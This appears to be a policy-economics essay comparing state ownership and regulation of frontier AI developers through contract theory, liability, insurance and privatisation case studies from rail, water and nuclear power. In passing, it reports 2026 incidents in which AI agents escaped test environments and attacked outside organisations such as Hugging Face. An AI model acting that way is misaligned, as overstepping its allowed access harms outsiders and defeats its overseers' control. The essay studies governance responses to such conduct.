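Fines of any size deter carelessness only if inspectors can sometimes prove it. If they prove it one time in ten, a fine above $200 million makes the careful search the cheaper choice.

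### What an owner can see and do

If officials at a state-owned laboratory suspect that a search was careless, they can order another one without proof, while a regulator must first find a rule that the company has broken.

A government may also know more about a developer it owns than about one it regulates. Schmidt (1995), in *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization*, argues that access to a firm's inside information is a residual right that comes with ownership. He thinks the British government probably found it harder to get detailed information about British Telecom once the company was private. A private owner can hand over its accounts and still mislead a regulator, for example by setting the prices that one part of the firm charges another. If Google charged its AI laboratory twice as much for the chips used in safety research, the laboratory's reported safety spending would rise without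 any extra research. A log of computing use, like the one Dean and Larsen propose, would be harder to distort in this way.

### How ignorance makes a threat believable

Ownership also has a drawback, because a government can gain from knowing less. *The Costs and Benefits of Privatization* (Schmidt, 1996) describes privatisation as a way for a government to credibly threaten to cut a firm's subsidies if its costs are high. The 1995 paper contains a simpler version, in which the manager buys the firm.

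Suppose a government pays a laboratory to test AI models for dangers. The first test is worth about $10 million to the public, and each further test is worth about $1 million less than the one before. Each test costs $2 million if the manager has found an efficient method and $4 million if he hasn't. The best number of tests is eight at the low cost and six at the high cost.

A government that owns the laboratory sees the cost, orders the best number and pays for it. The manager earns the same salary whether or not he makes a special effort, so he makes none, and finds the efficient method only 20 per cent of the time.

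If the manager owns the laboratory, the government can't see whether each test costs him $2 million or $4 million. It offers him a choice of eight tests for $24 million or four for $16 million. At the low cost he earns $8 million from either deal, so he may as well accept the larger one. At the high cost he would lose $8 million on the larger deal, so he takes the smaller one and breaks even. The public would be better off with six tests when the cost is high. But if the government offered $24 million for six, a low-cost manager could pretend to have high costs and earn $12 million, so the government would have to pay him $4 million more to run eight.

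The $8 million profit gives the manager a reason to look for the efficient method. If spending *e* million dollars on the search raises his chance of success to 0.2 + √(0.075*e*), he spends $1.2 million and finds the method half the time.

| | State laboratory | Private laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the efficient method | 20% | 50% |
| Tests if the cost is low | 8 | 8 |
| Tests if the cost is high | 6 | 4 |
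| Public's average gain | $20.8 million | $22.8 million |

The last figure includes the $2.8 million that the manager pays for the laboratory, which is what he expects to earn from it. A state owner could also announce that it will buy only four tests if costs are high, but nobody would believe it, because once the state sees that costs are high, it does better by paying for six. If the manager's effort made no difference, state ownership would be slightly better, because the state never buys too few tests.

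In this model, savings never lower quality. At an AI developer they often would, so stronger incentives to save would also mean more cuts to quality. Schmidt's result applies better to the cost of obeying safety rules. Suppose a developer's agents keep escaping from their test environment, and the developer claims a proper fix would take a year. A government owner would know whether that was true and, if it was, might let training continue in the meantime. A regulator who can't tell may refuse, and a company that expects a refusal has a reason to work on the fix early.

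Schmidt says the model's main drawback is that it simply assumes the government knows less about a private firm than about one it owns. For AI developers, how much the government knows depends partly on policy. Inspectors who look for dangers will also learn how expensive they are to fix, and may then find it harder to refuse exceptions. To learn about the dangers without making exceptions harder to refuse, a government would have to ask companies a lot about their dangers and little about their costs.

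Schmidt also summarises a model from the same period by Carl Shapiro and Robert Willig. In it, the official who supervises a firm may have aims that parliament doesn't share, and he finds it harder to pursue them if he knows less about the firm. For example, a minister who wanted a chatbot to praise his party could arrange this more easily if his own staff controlled the laboratory's training data.

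In the other model, by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, a manager can make an investment that benefits him as long as it stays in the firm. A government owner will move it elsewhere if it is more useful there, and the manager doesn't invest because he foresees this. A safety team might similarly hesitate to build a tool for inspecting models if officials were likely to give the tool and the team's chips to another agency. But the manager of a regulated private firm answers to both the shareholders and the regulator, who reward him separately, and he makes less effort than he would if he dealt with the government alone. Schmidt objects that the model assumes the shareholders and the regulator can't agree on a single scheme.

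### Seven instruments

The table compares ways for a government to influence a developer's safety work. The entries are judgements based on the theory so far.

| Instrument | What part of safety it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing (permission before training or release) | Tests and safeguards that officials can describe in advance | Dangers that nobody listed |
| Outside audits | Whether the company follows its written procedures | Whether the procedures are any good, and work that leaves no record |
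| Embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company) | Careless work that a court couldn't prove | Anything they see but have no power to stop |
| Liability | Any harm that a court can trace to the company, foreseen or not | Losses greater than the company's worth |
| Compulsory insurance | Losses greater than the company's worth, up to the limit of the policy | Precautions that the insurer can't observe |
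| Emergency step-in powers | Dangers during a training run or after release | Emergencies that officials hear about too late |
| Ownership | Whatever officials notice and want to fix | Whatever they don't notice or prefer to ignore |

Unlike licensing and audits, which depend on rules written in advance, liability depends on the harm that results. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so nobody needs to have foreseen the danger or specified the right precaution. Negligence, the more common rule in accident law, requires a court to decide whether the company took reasonable care. That brings back the problem of judging the quality of precautions, although a court reviewing one accident with hindsight may judge better than an official who has to write a rule for all of them.

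Step-in powers can come close to ownership. If officials may take over a training run whenever they think it necessary, they hold the residual control rights over it, while shareholders still bear the cost. Narrower powers leave the company more control but need a defined trigger. Governments may also use powers they already have, as the US government did in June when it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models.

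### A law that did not mention escapes

The European Union has the broadest legal powers over frontier developers. Its AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

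The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, had to answer additional questions. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, through which it may learn things that formal requests would not reveal.

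In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had broken into other organisations during tests. Some lawyers argued that the EU's AI Act didn't cover these models because they were still in testing and not yet on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. According to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though the Act exempts research.

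The Act was written for products, but the harm came from models that nobody had yet sold. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies would use their most capable systems internally first. They reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that most could be read so that "deploy" covers more than a public release. A court may agree with that reading, but until one does, a company can argue that it broke no rule.

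Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December the Commission had not fined anyone and was planning formal proceedings, which could start that month or in January. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, it was still establishing what had happened and whether its law applied, whereas an owner could have ordered new test procedures the day after the attack.

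Even a clear violation might be worth the fine. A company with $50 billion in annual sales would pay at most $1.5 billion. If skipping a safeguard avoided a delay that would cost $500 million in profit, the maximum fine would deter the company only if it saw more than a one-in-three chance of paying it. Losing access to the European market would cost far more, but the company might doubt that the Commission would impose a ban that also hurt the European businesses using its models. Bloomberg adds that formal probes could raise tensions with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

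The EU can regulate any developer that wants to sell in its market, including other countries' state-owned laboratories, but it can't nationalise companies based in California.

To make gaps like this less damaging, Winter and Bullock propose in *Radical Optionality* that governments put definitions in rules that officials can update faster than a statute. They also want governments to start building up their powers to gather information and test models now, because this takes years. They claim the burden on companies would be negligible. That is plausible for reporting requirements, but a company may reasonably worry that officials could later redefine its obligations.

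### American rules and promises

Congress has passed no comparable law, so the main constraints on American developers are state laws and their own promises. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and can't retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons, so Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a twentieth of what the company in the first example saved with its careless search.

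Another California law, also in force since January, bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own. That matters for cases about agents, such as the state's lawsuit against OpenAI. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a law on audits, which can reveal more than a developer chooses to publish.

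At federal level, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord that six companies signed in September is only a page long. On 3 December they agreed on dates with the administration, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

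- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor and announces how it will set up controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum standards for those controls in place, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

Each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning the auditors and paying them from a common fund.

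The accord may still acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If a developer without an outside auditor caused an accident, the victims' lawyers could argue that it had been less careful than the rest of the industry. Conversely, a developer that had done everything in the accord could claim that it had taken reasonable care, however weak its audits were.

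Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration's new Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify. An agency with these powers can learn some of what an owner would know, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

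### Private certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that a central regulator can adapt quickly enough. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing their models. The bodies would compete, so the public could find out which approach works.

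Ball wants certification bodies to oversee the whole company instead of individual models, partly because developers now update their models almost weekly. This would include models that only a developer's staff use, which the EU is struggling to cover. Certification bodies could also pass safety information between rivals, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

The weak point is the competition between the bodies. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million a year for its customers' misuse, so a certificate is worth that much to it. If one body requires $60 million of safety work and another requires $20 million, the developer will choose the second. It then has no reason to do more, because it no longer pays for the harm. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but the government would have to judge how well each body inspects, and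 that quality is also hard to prove.

The protection covers only misuse by customers, so a developer whose own agents attacked outsiders would remain liable. The bodies would therefore depend on developers accepting extra oversight of such dangers to get protection against claims over customer misuse.

### Compulsory insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers can improve safety by monitoring policyholders, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them, and that this can more than offset moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. It expects insurance to work best for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the insured company's customers, since the market does little to prevent those.

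Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and the developer is worth $40 billion. Precautions costing $300 million would cut the chance of a disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which is worth $500 million to the public. The table shows what the precautions are worth to the developer under strict liability.

| Insurance | Value of the precautions to the developer | Does it take them? |
|---|---|---|
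| None | $200 million | No |
| $10 billion of cover, with a premium that fully reflects the precautions | $250 million | No |
| $100 billion of cover, with a premium that fully reflects the precautions | $500 million | Yes |
| $100 billion of cover, with the same premium whether or not it takes them | Nothing | No |

With full cover, the developer takes the precautions only if the insurer passes on at least 60 per cent of the reduction in risk through a lower premium. Full cover is therefore worse than no insurance if the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one.

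The paper therefore prefers a narrow and deep mandate, covering a few major developers for the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally the developers would share a mutual, a single specialised insurer that they owned together. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to want them inspected. A single insurer would also have no competitors, and so no need to underprice the risk to gain customers, as insurers in other industries have sometimes done. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover, because they would leave the risk with that company.

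The largest difficulty is pricing. Insurers of frontier AI would have to set premiums for a kind of disaster that has never happened, without the millions of past accidents that car insurers can learn from. The fund that a mutual's members pay into might also be far smaller than the damage, and one disaster could ruin several members at once. Governments that mandate insurance might also feel less need to set safety rules themselves, an objection the paper discusses. The author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which might gain from such a mandate, though he states that the company did not fund the research.

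## Safety after railways, utilities and nuclear plants were privatised

Governments that sold state industries in the 1980s and 1990s usually relied on regulators to make the new owners maintain safety. Critics still expected profit-seeking owners to spend less on it, as the private owner does in the 1997 model. Accident and death records provide a test of this prediction, but the industries changed ownership in different ways.

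| Case | Owner before | Owner after |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1994–97 | The state | Private companies, until a company without shareholders took over the track in 2002 |
| Japanese railways, 1987 | The state | Separate companies, most of which the state sold years later |
| Argentine water, 1990s | Mostly public companies | Private companies in about 30 per cent of municipalities |
| English water, 1989 | The state | Private companies |
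| American nuclear reactors, from 1999 | Private utilities with regulated prices | Private companies that sell electricity at market prices |

In the American case, one kind of private company replaced another, and the main difference was how they earned their money. The case can't show how a public owner would have behaved, but it's good evidence on how a private owner behaves when a breakdown costs it revenue.

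### Railways in Britain and Japan

State-owned British Rail ran both the tracks and the trains. The government divided it among dozens of private companies, and one of them, Railtrack, took over the tracks and signals.

*Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) compares accidents after privatisation with the number expected if safety had kept improving as it did under British Rail. Between 1967 and 1993, for example, fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre fell by 5 per cent a year. Evans extended such trends over the nine or ten years after privatisation. The table gives his results as they appear in his 2010 OECD report, *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways*.

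| Type of accident | Expected from the old trend | Actual | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as someone hit by a train | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 (11.4) |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
| All significant train accidents, mostly not fatal | 1,146 | 915 | −231 (55) |

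All four types of accident were rarer than the old trend implied. Only the first and last rows show clear improvements, because a difference has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In the third row, the number of accidents could have nearly doubled without giving a clear result.

The only measure that was worse than expected was deaths in train collisions and derailments, with 59 against an expected 39.6. The collision at Ladbroke Grove in 1999 killed 31 people, more than the difference. Evans saw no specific link between that accident and privatisation, since British Rail would have been running the same types of train. The journalist Christian Wolmar argued that neither this accident nor the Hatfield derailment a year later would have happened under British Rail. Evans finds that plausible but replies that people can identify the accidents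 that happened after a change and not the ones it prevented.

Privatisation also came with a much bigger regulator. The Railway Inspectorate had about 35 staff in the mid-1980s, 71 in 1994 and 186 in 2002. By 2006, the Inspectorate and a new accident investigation branch together had about 245. The OECD report attributes most of this growth to the restructuring, because inspectors had many more companies and documents to check. Evans therefore measured the combined effect of private ownership and closer supervision. A government that sold a railway without hiring more inspectors might have had worse safety results.

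In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Japan*, Evans applied the same method to collisions, derailments and train fires. The number of these accidents fell from 60 in 1971 to 20 in 1986, the last year of Japanese National Railways, and to 7 in 2006. The accident rate was about 18 per cent lower after privatisation than the common trend implied, but the standard error was 10 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The result was similar without the Shinkansen high-speed lines, which have hardly any accidents and carried a growing share of the trains.

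The Japanese result is weaker evidence about ownership than it looks. In 1987 the government split the railway into companies but kept their shares, and it began selling shares in the largest ones only in the 1990s. In this theory's terms, the state kept residual control for years after the date Evans used. Evans also counted every accident equally, so the Amagasaki derailment of April 2005, which killed 107 people, counts as one of nine accidents that year. The driver was speeding to make up lost time, and investigators thought he may have feared the company's punishments for delays.

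*The Solution to Safety Crisis in Railways after Privatisation* attributes the many accidents and faults at JR Hokkaido, one of the successors to Japanese National Railways, to excessive cost cutting. But the state never sold JR Hokkaido, which serves a thinly populated island and loses money. Its record is therefore better evidence that inadequate budgets harm safety than that private ownership does.

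American railways, which were privately owned throughout, also became less safe when money ran short. According to Ian Savage, whose work the OECD report summarises, financially weak railways stopped investing in their track in the 1960s, and broken rails derailed more trains. Safety improved after the government let the railways set their own prices and gave a federal agency stronger safety powers. Savage thinks the railways could then afford to invest and the agency made sure they did.

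### A cracked rail with many owners

The British accident that most resembles the 1997 model happened at Hatfield, north of London, on 17 October 2000. A rail broke into pieces under an express train travelling at 185 kilometres an hour, killing four people and injuring more than 70. Kemp explains in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* that repeated loads from passing wheels had made cracks grow in the rail. British Rail had studied this kind of fatigue in the 1970s, and a December 1999 letter warned that Railtrack's rules weren't enough to guard against it.

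Railtrack had passed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to contractors, and one of them, a division of Balfour Beatty, inspected and repaired this track. The official inquiry found that the contractor had managed the work badly and that Railtrack had supervised it badly. The Railtrack manager responsible for quality standards in the area told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety". His job description required an excellent knowledge of both. MPs investigating afterwards pointed out that adequate earlier maintenance would have made the emergency repairs then under way unnecessary, according to Public Finance's *MPs give Railtrack a rough ride* (2000).

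The contracts also made repairs expensive, because Railtrack had to pay train companies when it closed a line. A former train company director, writing in the trade magazine Passenger Transport, blames these payments for deferred maintenance. He recalls that his board was delighted after a month of disruption because the company would make more from compensation than from fares. The cracked rail was due to be replaced a month after the crash. The Evatt Foundation, an Australian research institute, reports that the rail would probably have been replaced much sooner if Railtrack and the engineers had agreed on a time during the busy summer.

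Suppose a track company would owe £1 million in compensation if it replaced a rail in summer, but only £200,000 if it waited until autumn. Suppose waiting also adds a 1 per cent chance of a crash that would cost the company £50 million and society as a whole £200 million. Waiting saves the company £800,000 and adds only £500,000 to its expected losses, so it waits. It shouldn't, because waiting adds £2 million to society's expected losses.

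Railtrack's owners eventually lost heavily. The company went into administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2001, and Network Rail took over the track a year later. Network Rail had no shareholders, and official statistics have counted it as part of the public sector since 2014. Kemp writes that Network Rail replaced and ground rails more intensively than either Railtrack or British Rail had, but that this required a 200 per cent increase in subsidy. Because the track got a new owner and much more money at about the same time, nobody can separate the effects of the two.

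As Railtrack's successor, Network Rail also inherited the prosecution, and a court found it guilty of breaking health and safety law. A government that took over a failing AI developer might likewise have to pay for harm the old owners caused.

Kemp mainly criticises how the government divided the industry. Train builders, leasing companies, train operators and the track owner each made choices that affected the rails. Under British Rail one chairman was accountable for the result, but after privatisation nobody below the transport ministry was. Kemp doesn't think splitting the industry had to be dangerous, since airlines, airports and air traffic control are separate organisations and flying is very safe. He also says British Rail had never managed the contact between wheels and rails especially well, and had left this kind of fatigue out of its own specifications for new trains.

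An AI agent can go wrong in a similar way. One company trains the model, another runs it on its chips, a third connects it to customers' accounts, and a fourth writes the tools it uses. Each may meet its contract while the combined system does something none of them tested for. Nationalising the developer would put only one of the four under public control. If the government took over training but left sales to private companies, it would add another boundary, roughly as Britain did when it separated track from trains.

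AI developers can easily neglect maintenance too. A model's safeguards need repair as users find ways round them, even after the best engineers have moved on to newer models. A developer that leaves its safety testing to contractors may end up like Railtrack, with no one on staff who can judge the results.

The safety record since Hatfield is good, but it was achieved under a mixed system of public track and mostly private trains. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, found no fatal collision, derailment or overrun in the twelve years to 2019. This is partly because of a device that stops trains at red signals, and Evans says the device has nothing to do with privatisation. RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* records two fatal train accidents since then, at Carmont in 2020 and Talerddig in 2024.

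The British government is now taking over the trains as well. By June 2026 it ran nine of its 14 contracted operators and planned to take over the rest by the end of 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Transfer of Govia Thameslink Railway's services into public ownership* (2026). A bill before Parliament would reunite track and most passenger trains in one state company, Great British Railways. Burges Salmon's *The Railways Bill* (2026) explains that the rail regulator couldn't fine this company for breaching its licence, though the regulator's safety powers would stay the same. A fine on a state company mostly moves public money from one account to another, so a regulator of a state-owned AI laboratory would likewise need to rely on orders, publicity and consequences for its leaders' careers.

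### Water in Argentina and England

The strongest evidence that privatisation can save lives comes from Argentina, where some municipalities privatised their water supply at different times in the 1990s and most didn't. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2004) compares the change in child deaths in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if deaths fell from 50 to 40 per 10,000 children in places that privatised and from 50 to 43.5 elsewhere, the estimated effect of privatisation would be the extra fall of 3.5, or 8 per cent of the 43.5 deaths expected without it.

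Child mortality fell by 26 per cent in the poorest areas where water services were privatised, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Water of Life* (2005). IDP's *Can privatization of the basic sanitation sector help combat child mortality?* (2020) reports that the study covered 165,542 child deaths between 1990 and 1999. If better hospitals or richer families explained the fall, deaths from causes unrelated to water should have fallen too. Those deaths showed no link with privatisation, and only deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases fell.

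The private operators connected more households to water and sewers, and poor areas had the most homes without a connection. A contract can specify how many homes a company must connect, and an inspector can count them. Under the 1997 model, private firms should deliver this kind of quality. The study ends in 1999. In 2006 the government cancelled the Buenos Aires contract after years of argument over prices, and a company that expects its contract to be cancelled has less reason to keep investing.

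The government sold the ten regional water and sewerage companies of England and Wales in 1989, after writing off their debts. Tap water, which companies must test against fixed limits, now passes more than 99.9 per cent of tests. The record on sewage is worse. When heavy rain fills the sewers, the companies may release diluted sewage into rivers through storm overflows, and for decades nobody measured most of these releases. The Environment Agency has since required monitors on every storm overflow in England, and it recorded about 3.6 million hours of spills in 2024. It also counted 75 serious pollution incidents that year, up from 47 in 2023.

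The companies also did much of their own testing. Ofwat, the financial regulator, found in 2019 that Southern Water had deliberately misreported the performance of its sewage works, and in 2021 a court fined the company £90 million for thousands of illegal discharges between 2010 and 2015. Thames Water, the largest water company, had debts approaching £20 billion by 2025. In May 2025 Ofwat fined it £122.7 million, mostly for failures at its sewage works and partly for paying dividends it shouldn't have.

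Households can't change their water company, so a company that spills sewage keeps its customers. It is harder to tell whether a public owner would have spilled less, because Scottish Water, which is still public, had monitors on only a small share of its overflows when all of England's had them. The English companies may look worse partly because more of their spills were recorded. Similarly, AI developers that report safety problems honestly can look worse than those that disclose less.

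### American reactors that changed hands

From 1999, American utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's roughly 100 nuclear reactors to independent producers. Before that, state officials set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, so customers paid for much of the electricity that replaced an idle reactor's output. An independent producer earns nothing from a reactor that isn't running.

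At $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $1.2 million a day. Suppose a $3 million repair would cut the chance of a 20-day shutdown by 15 percentage points. The shutdown would cost $24 million in lost sales, so the repair saves an expected $3.6 million, and the independent company gains $0.6 million. A utility whose customers bear 80 per cent of both the repair bill and the lost sales gains only $0.12 million. Both companies would benefit from making the repair, but the utility has much less incentive to look for such repairs.

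Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and the concentration of reactors in fewer companies raised output by about 10 per cent, mainly because reactors stood idle less often and for shorter periods. Some politicians had feared that owners chasing output would ignore safety (Hausman, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, 2011), while others had expected better management.

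The published version, Hausman (2014), compared reactors that changed hands with those that didn't, using the same method as the Argentine study. Writing for the LSE (2014), she reports falls in all four of her main measures:

- unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction
- fires
- serious enforcement actions by the regulator
- employees' exposure to radiation

The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* reports errors in the data and methods behind this kind of study. With its corrections, the effect on emergency shutdowns is much smaller, and it is no longer statistically significant if the analysis uses only data from before 2008 or leaves out 2008 and 2009. The safest conclusion is that the sales didn't make reactors measurably less safe.

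Two of the four measures are also tied to revenue. An emergency shutdown is a malfunction that also stops sales. Workers receive most of their radiation during maintenance while the reactor is stopped, so shorter stops reduce their exposure even if nobody takes more care. The results are weaker evidence about slow damage that doesn't interrupt production.

Slow damage of this kind nearly caused a disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to close the reactor by the end of December to look for cracks. The owner, then still a conventional utility, asked for more time, and the commission let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through most of the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick. The plant stayed shut for two years. Because an idle reactor costs money, the owner had a reason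 to prevent breakdowns but also a reason to delay an inspection that might reveal a problem.

### Would an unsafe model stop earning?

Hausman argues that in a competitive electricity market, nuclear plant managers gain by avoiding safety incidents. A reactor's protection system shuts it down automatically when a measurement goes outside its limits, so the plant loses revenue when conditions become dangerous, whether or not its owner cares about safety.

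AI companies have far more revenue to lose. Anthropic's reported sales imply about $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. But an unsafe model usually goes on selling, whereas a reactor that has been shut down sells no electricity. The model still works for other customers when someone uses it to plan an attack, and no instrument switches it off. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI's annualised revenue still rose by 70 per cent in that quarter, according to Ryan, though new products may have hidden some damage to its reputation.

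Suppose monitoring costs a developer $50 million a year and reduces the chance of a serious incident from 20 to 10 per cent. If an incident would take the model off the market for ten days, at a cost of $100 million a day, the monitoring is worth $100 million to the developer. If sales would continue and the incident would cost only $100 million in fines and legal fees, the monitoring is worth $10 million, and the developer has no commercial reason to pay for it.

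| Event | Does the owner lose sales at once? |
|---|---|
| A reactor malfunctions | Yes, because it shuts down |
| A model gives customers unreliable answers | Some, as customers leave |
| Officials restrict access to a model | Yes, for as long as the restriction lasts |
| Agents escape during training | No, though the pause may delay the next model |
| A customer uses a model to harm outsiders | No, unless the developer withdraws it |

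The closest AI equivalent of an idle reactor was the restriction that stopped Anthropic from selling access to its most advanced models in June 2026. The government could make lost sales a regular incentive for safety by requiring developers to withdraw a model after certain kinds of incident. The rule would have to apply no matter who discovered the incident. Otherwise, developers would gain by not looking for incidents, as at Davis-Besse.

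Pausing training costs an AI developer less than idling a reactor costs its owner, because the developer can keep selling its existing models. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September stopped its frontier training but not its main business. The lower cost makes it easier for a developer to stop when something goes wrong, but gives it less reason to prevent the problem. A state-owned laboratory with a fixed budget and no customers would lose no revenue from a pause, so in this respect it would resemble an independent reactor owner even less than a private AI developer does.

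Regulators are part of the reason nuclear power and railways have good safety records. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every American plant and can order a reactor to stop. No American agency has a comparable licensing system for frontier models. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators into their companies. These evaluators would resemble the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, but would have no power to stop anything. Britain began hiring more railway inspectors before it privatised the railways, while AI developers grew large before any regulator had much experience with them.

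Bringing plants under fewer operators may have helped too. A company that runs a dozen reactors can move its best managers between plants and apply what it learns at one to the others. Davis and Wolfram's result combines the effects of this concentration and the change in prices, so how much each contributed is uncertain. An AI developer can copy a fix to every customer within hours, faster than any reactor owner, but it copies mistakes just as quickly. Its experience also goes out of date sooner, because it replaces its models within months while a reactor runs for decades.

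Nuclear companies also have a reason to watch one another. They feared that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and shares lessons between them. An AI developer might instead gain customers when a rival has an accident, and would then have less reason to help prevent one. But if it expected governments to respond to an accident by restricting every developer, it would have a commercial reason to want its rivals inspected.

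## Rare catastrophes that no owner can observe in advance

Railways and nuclear reactors have had enough accidents for researchers to compare safety under public and private ownership, but frontier AI has not yet had a catastrophe. The incidents that leading developers have disclosed involved neither damage above $1 billion nor widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Without an accident record, governments have to rely more on theory, and the theory of Hart and colleagues rests on assumptions that fit prisons better than rare catastrophes.

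### Assumptions that fail

The 1997 model assumes that the government and the manager can both see how much quality a cost cut destroys, even if neither could prove it in court. In a prison, for example, an official can count the fights. But if an AI developer shortens a safety test, the damage may be a slightly higher chance of disaster, and neither the government nor the manager knows how much higher.

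The model also assumes that the damage from a cost cut never exceeds the saving. Hart and colleagues call this an "important substantive assumption" and suggest that leaving prison guards untrained could violate it. A risk of catastrophe can easily do so. If a cut saves $10 million but adds a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion disaster, its expected damage is $100 million, ten times the saving. People who dislike risk would put the damage higher still, but the model assumes both sides are indifferent to risk.

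Renegotiation also fails, because in the model it happens before anyone carries out a cut, whereas the first clear sign of damage may be the catastrophe itself. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that losing control of AI systems more powerful than people would be irreversible, which would leave nothing to renegotiate.

The model also assumes that nobody runs out of money. In reality, a company worth $1.3 trillion can't lose more than that, so the cut above would save it $10 million and cost it only $1.3 million on average. The US government couldn't pay for the disaster either, since $100 trillion is more than three times annual US GDP.

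### Cutting costs without seeing the damage

In the earlier worked example, effort *e* produces savings of 2√e, each dollar saved causes *d* dollars of damage, and amounts are in units of $10 million. Suppose the public manager is irreplaceable (λ = 1) and nobody can see the damage.

The private owner still stops at e = 1 because he does not count the damage. His cuts save 2, take 1 unit of effort and do 2d of damage, for a net gain of 1 − 2d.

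The public manager and the government now bargain over the saving alone, instead of the saving minus the damage, and he gets half of it, √e. Another unit of effort is worth 1/(2√e) to him, so he stops at e = 1/4. His cuts save 1, take 0.25 units of effort and cause damage *d*, so the net gain is 0.75 − d. The table gives the net gain from cost cuts in millions of dollars.

| Damage per dollar saved (*d*) | Private owner | State owner that can't see the damage | State owner that sees it |
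|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | −10 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −30 | −12.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −190 | −92.5 | 0 |

If the owner can't see the damage, state ownership does better than private ownership when *d* exceeds 0.25, but does net harm when *d* exceeds 0.75. For any *d*, the state laboratory does half as much damage as the private one because its manager has weaker incentives to look for savings, not because anyone there is taking care. If the manager were half replaceable, the state laboratory would do only a quarter as much damage as the private one.

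When *d* is low, the state does slightly better if it can't see the damage. Its manager already looks for too few savings, and he would look for even fewer if the state could see the damage. Seeing the damage helps the state only when *d* is above 2/3.

If both sides can see the damage and *d* exceeds 1, a state owner refuses the cut. A private owner doesn't need permission, so the government has to pay him not to make it. If they split the gain from this deal equally, he receives his saving plus half the amount by which the damage exceeds it. At d = 2 the payment is 3√e, so he puts in 2.25 units of effort. He therefore spends $22.5 million searching for dangerous savings, and the government pays him $45 million to leave them unused. A ban would be cheaper if the government could describe the cut in a law.

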